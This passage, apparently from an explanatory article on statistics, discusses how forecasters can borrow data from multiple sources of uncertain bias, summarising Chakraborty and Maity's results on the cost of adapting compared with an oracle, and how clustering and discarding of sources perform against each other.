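Suppose the target has 100 observations and the model has 20 parameters. With 1,000 observations per source, n/(dn₀) is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, so a forecaster can match the oracle up to a constant factor. With a million observations per source, the ratio is 500, and no method can match the oracle in every situation. These figures ignore constants, which can depend on the number of sources, so they indicate only the scale of the problem. In the example with sources A and B, the formula gives 100, while the penalty for that particular gap was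 18.

To show that the extra error needn't exceed this order, Chakraborty and Maity split the target data in half. They pool one half with each possible group of sources in turn, then keep the group whose estimate is closest to the estimate from the other half. This resembles Tian and Feng's check on held-out data, but it compares whole groups.

The problem gets harder as sources are added. If the target and all the sources have the same number of observations, this method matches the oracle with up to about √d sources, where d is the number of parameters, and no method can match it with many more than d. For a model with 100 parameters, these limits are about 10 and 100 sources, again ignoring constants. Nobody yet knows what is possible between them.

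### Three kinds of knowledge that lower the cost

As in classification, knowing the order of the sources from closest to furthest helps. The forecaster starts with the own-data estimate, adds the sources one at a time in that order, and computes a margin of error around each pooled estimate. The forecaster then uses the largest pool for which all the margins up to that point share a common value. The error of this method is within a logarithmic factor of the oracle's. In the example with A and B, knowing which source is closer would be enough.

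The sources may also fall into clusters. Chakraborty and Maity analyse two clusters of similar size, where sources in the same cluster share the same parameter values and every dataset has the same number of observations. The forecaster can sort the sources by comparing them with one another, and then needs the target data only to choose between the two clusters and the own-data estimate. This raises the number of sources the forecaster can handle from about √d to about d, up to logarithmic factors. The number can't go much higher, because the hardest cases in their proof already consist of two clusters.

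Finally, the bad sources may be clearly separated from the target. The forecaster can then discard every source whose estimate is far from the target's, pool the rest, and match the oracle up to a constant factor. But each bad source must differ from the target by at least three times the typical error of the own-data estimate. With A and B, that would be a difference of at least 9.5, and the inaccurate source was off by only 3.

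Chakraborty and Maity compared discarding with clustering in simulations with 100 parameters and 400 observations per dataset. Half of the sources matched the target, and the other half were all off by the same amount. Both methods came close to the oracle when that amount was very small or very large, and both did worse in between. With 200 sources, half off by twice the typical own-data error, discarding's error was up to 64 times clustering's. When the sources had no clear clusters, discarding did better, but clustering's error was at most eight times discarding's.

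### Why choosing sources can still work in practice

The cost of adaptation compares a method with the oracle, not with the own-data estimate, so borrowing can still help when that cost is high. In the example with 20 parameters and a million observations per source, the own-data error is 20σ²/100 = 0.2σ², and the unavoidable error from confusing the sources is about σ²/100 = 0.01σ². Ignoring constants, a good method could therefore have about a twentieth of the own-data error and still have 500 times the oracle's error.

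Most practical tests compare a method only with an estimate from the target's own data. Successes such as Nibbering and Paap's forecasts for American firms therefore don't show how much worse the method does than an oracle, which would know in advance how best to use the sources. Stein's result doesn't show this either, since it guarantees only a lower total error than the own-data estimates.

The theorems also concern worst-case biases. Real sources may be so similar that choosing the wrong one hardly matters, or so different that the bad ones are easy to identify from the target data. Forecasters also often have information that the theorems assume they lack, such as which data are recent or which forecasters have done well on other questions.

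However, the theorems limit what a guarantee of correct selection can mean. Chakraborty and Maity point out that Tian and Feng's guarantee relies on a separation condition similar to the one above and doesn't show how selection mistakes affect the final estimate. *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models* (2026) describes a method that ranks sources by estimated distance from the target and keeps the closest ones. The method identifies the useful sources with high probability "under certain assumptions", but the forecaster has to specify how many to keep.

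Such guarantees don't cover the moderate biases that are hardest to detect. Before relying on one, a forecaster can compare the separation it requires with the standard error of the own-data estimate and ask whether smaller biases are plausible. If they are, collecting more target data will help to find the good sources, while collecting more source data won't. In the example with A and B, having 100 target observations instead of 10 would reduce the smallest error that a method could guarantee from about 1.8 to about 0.44.
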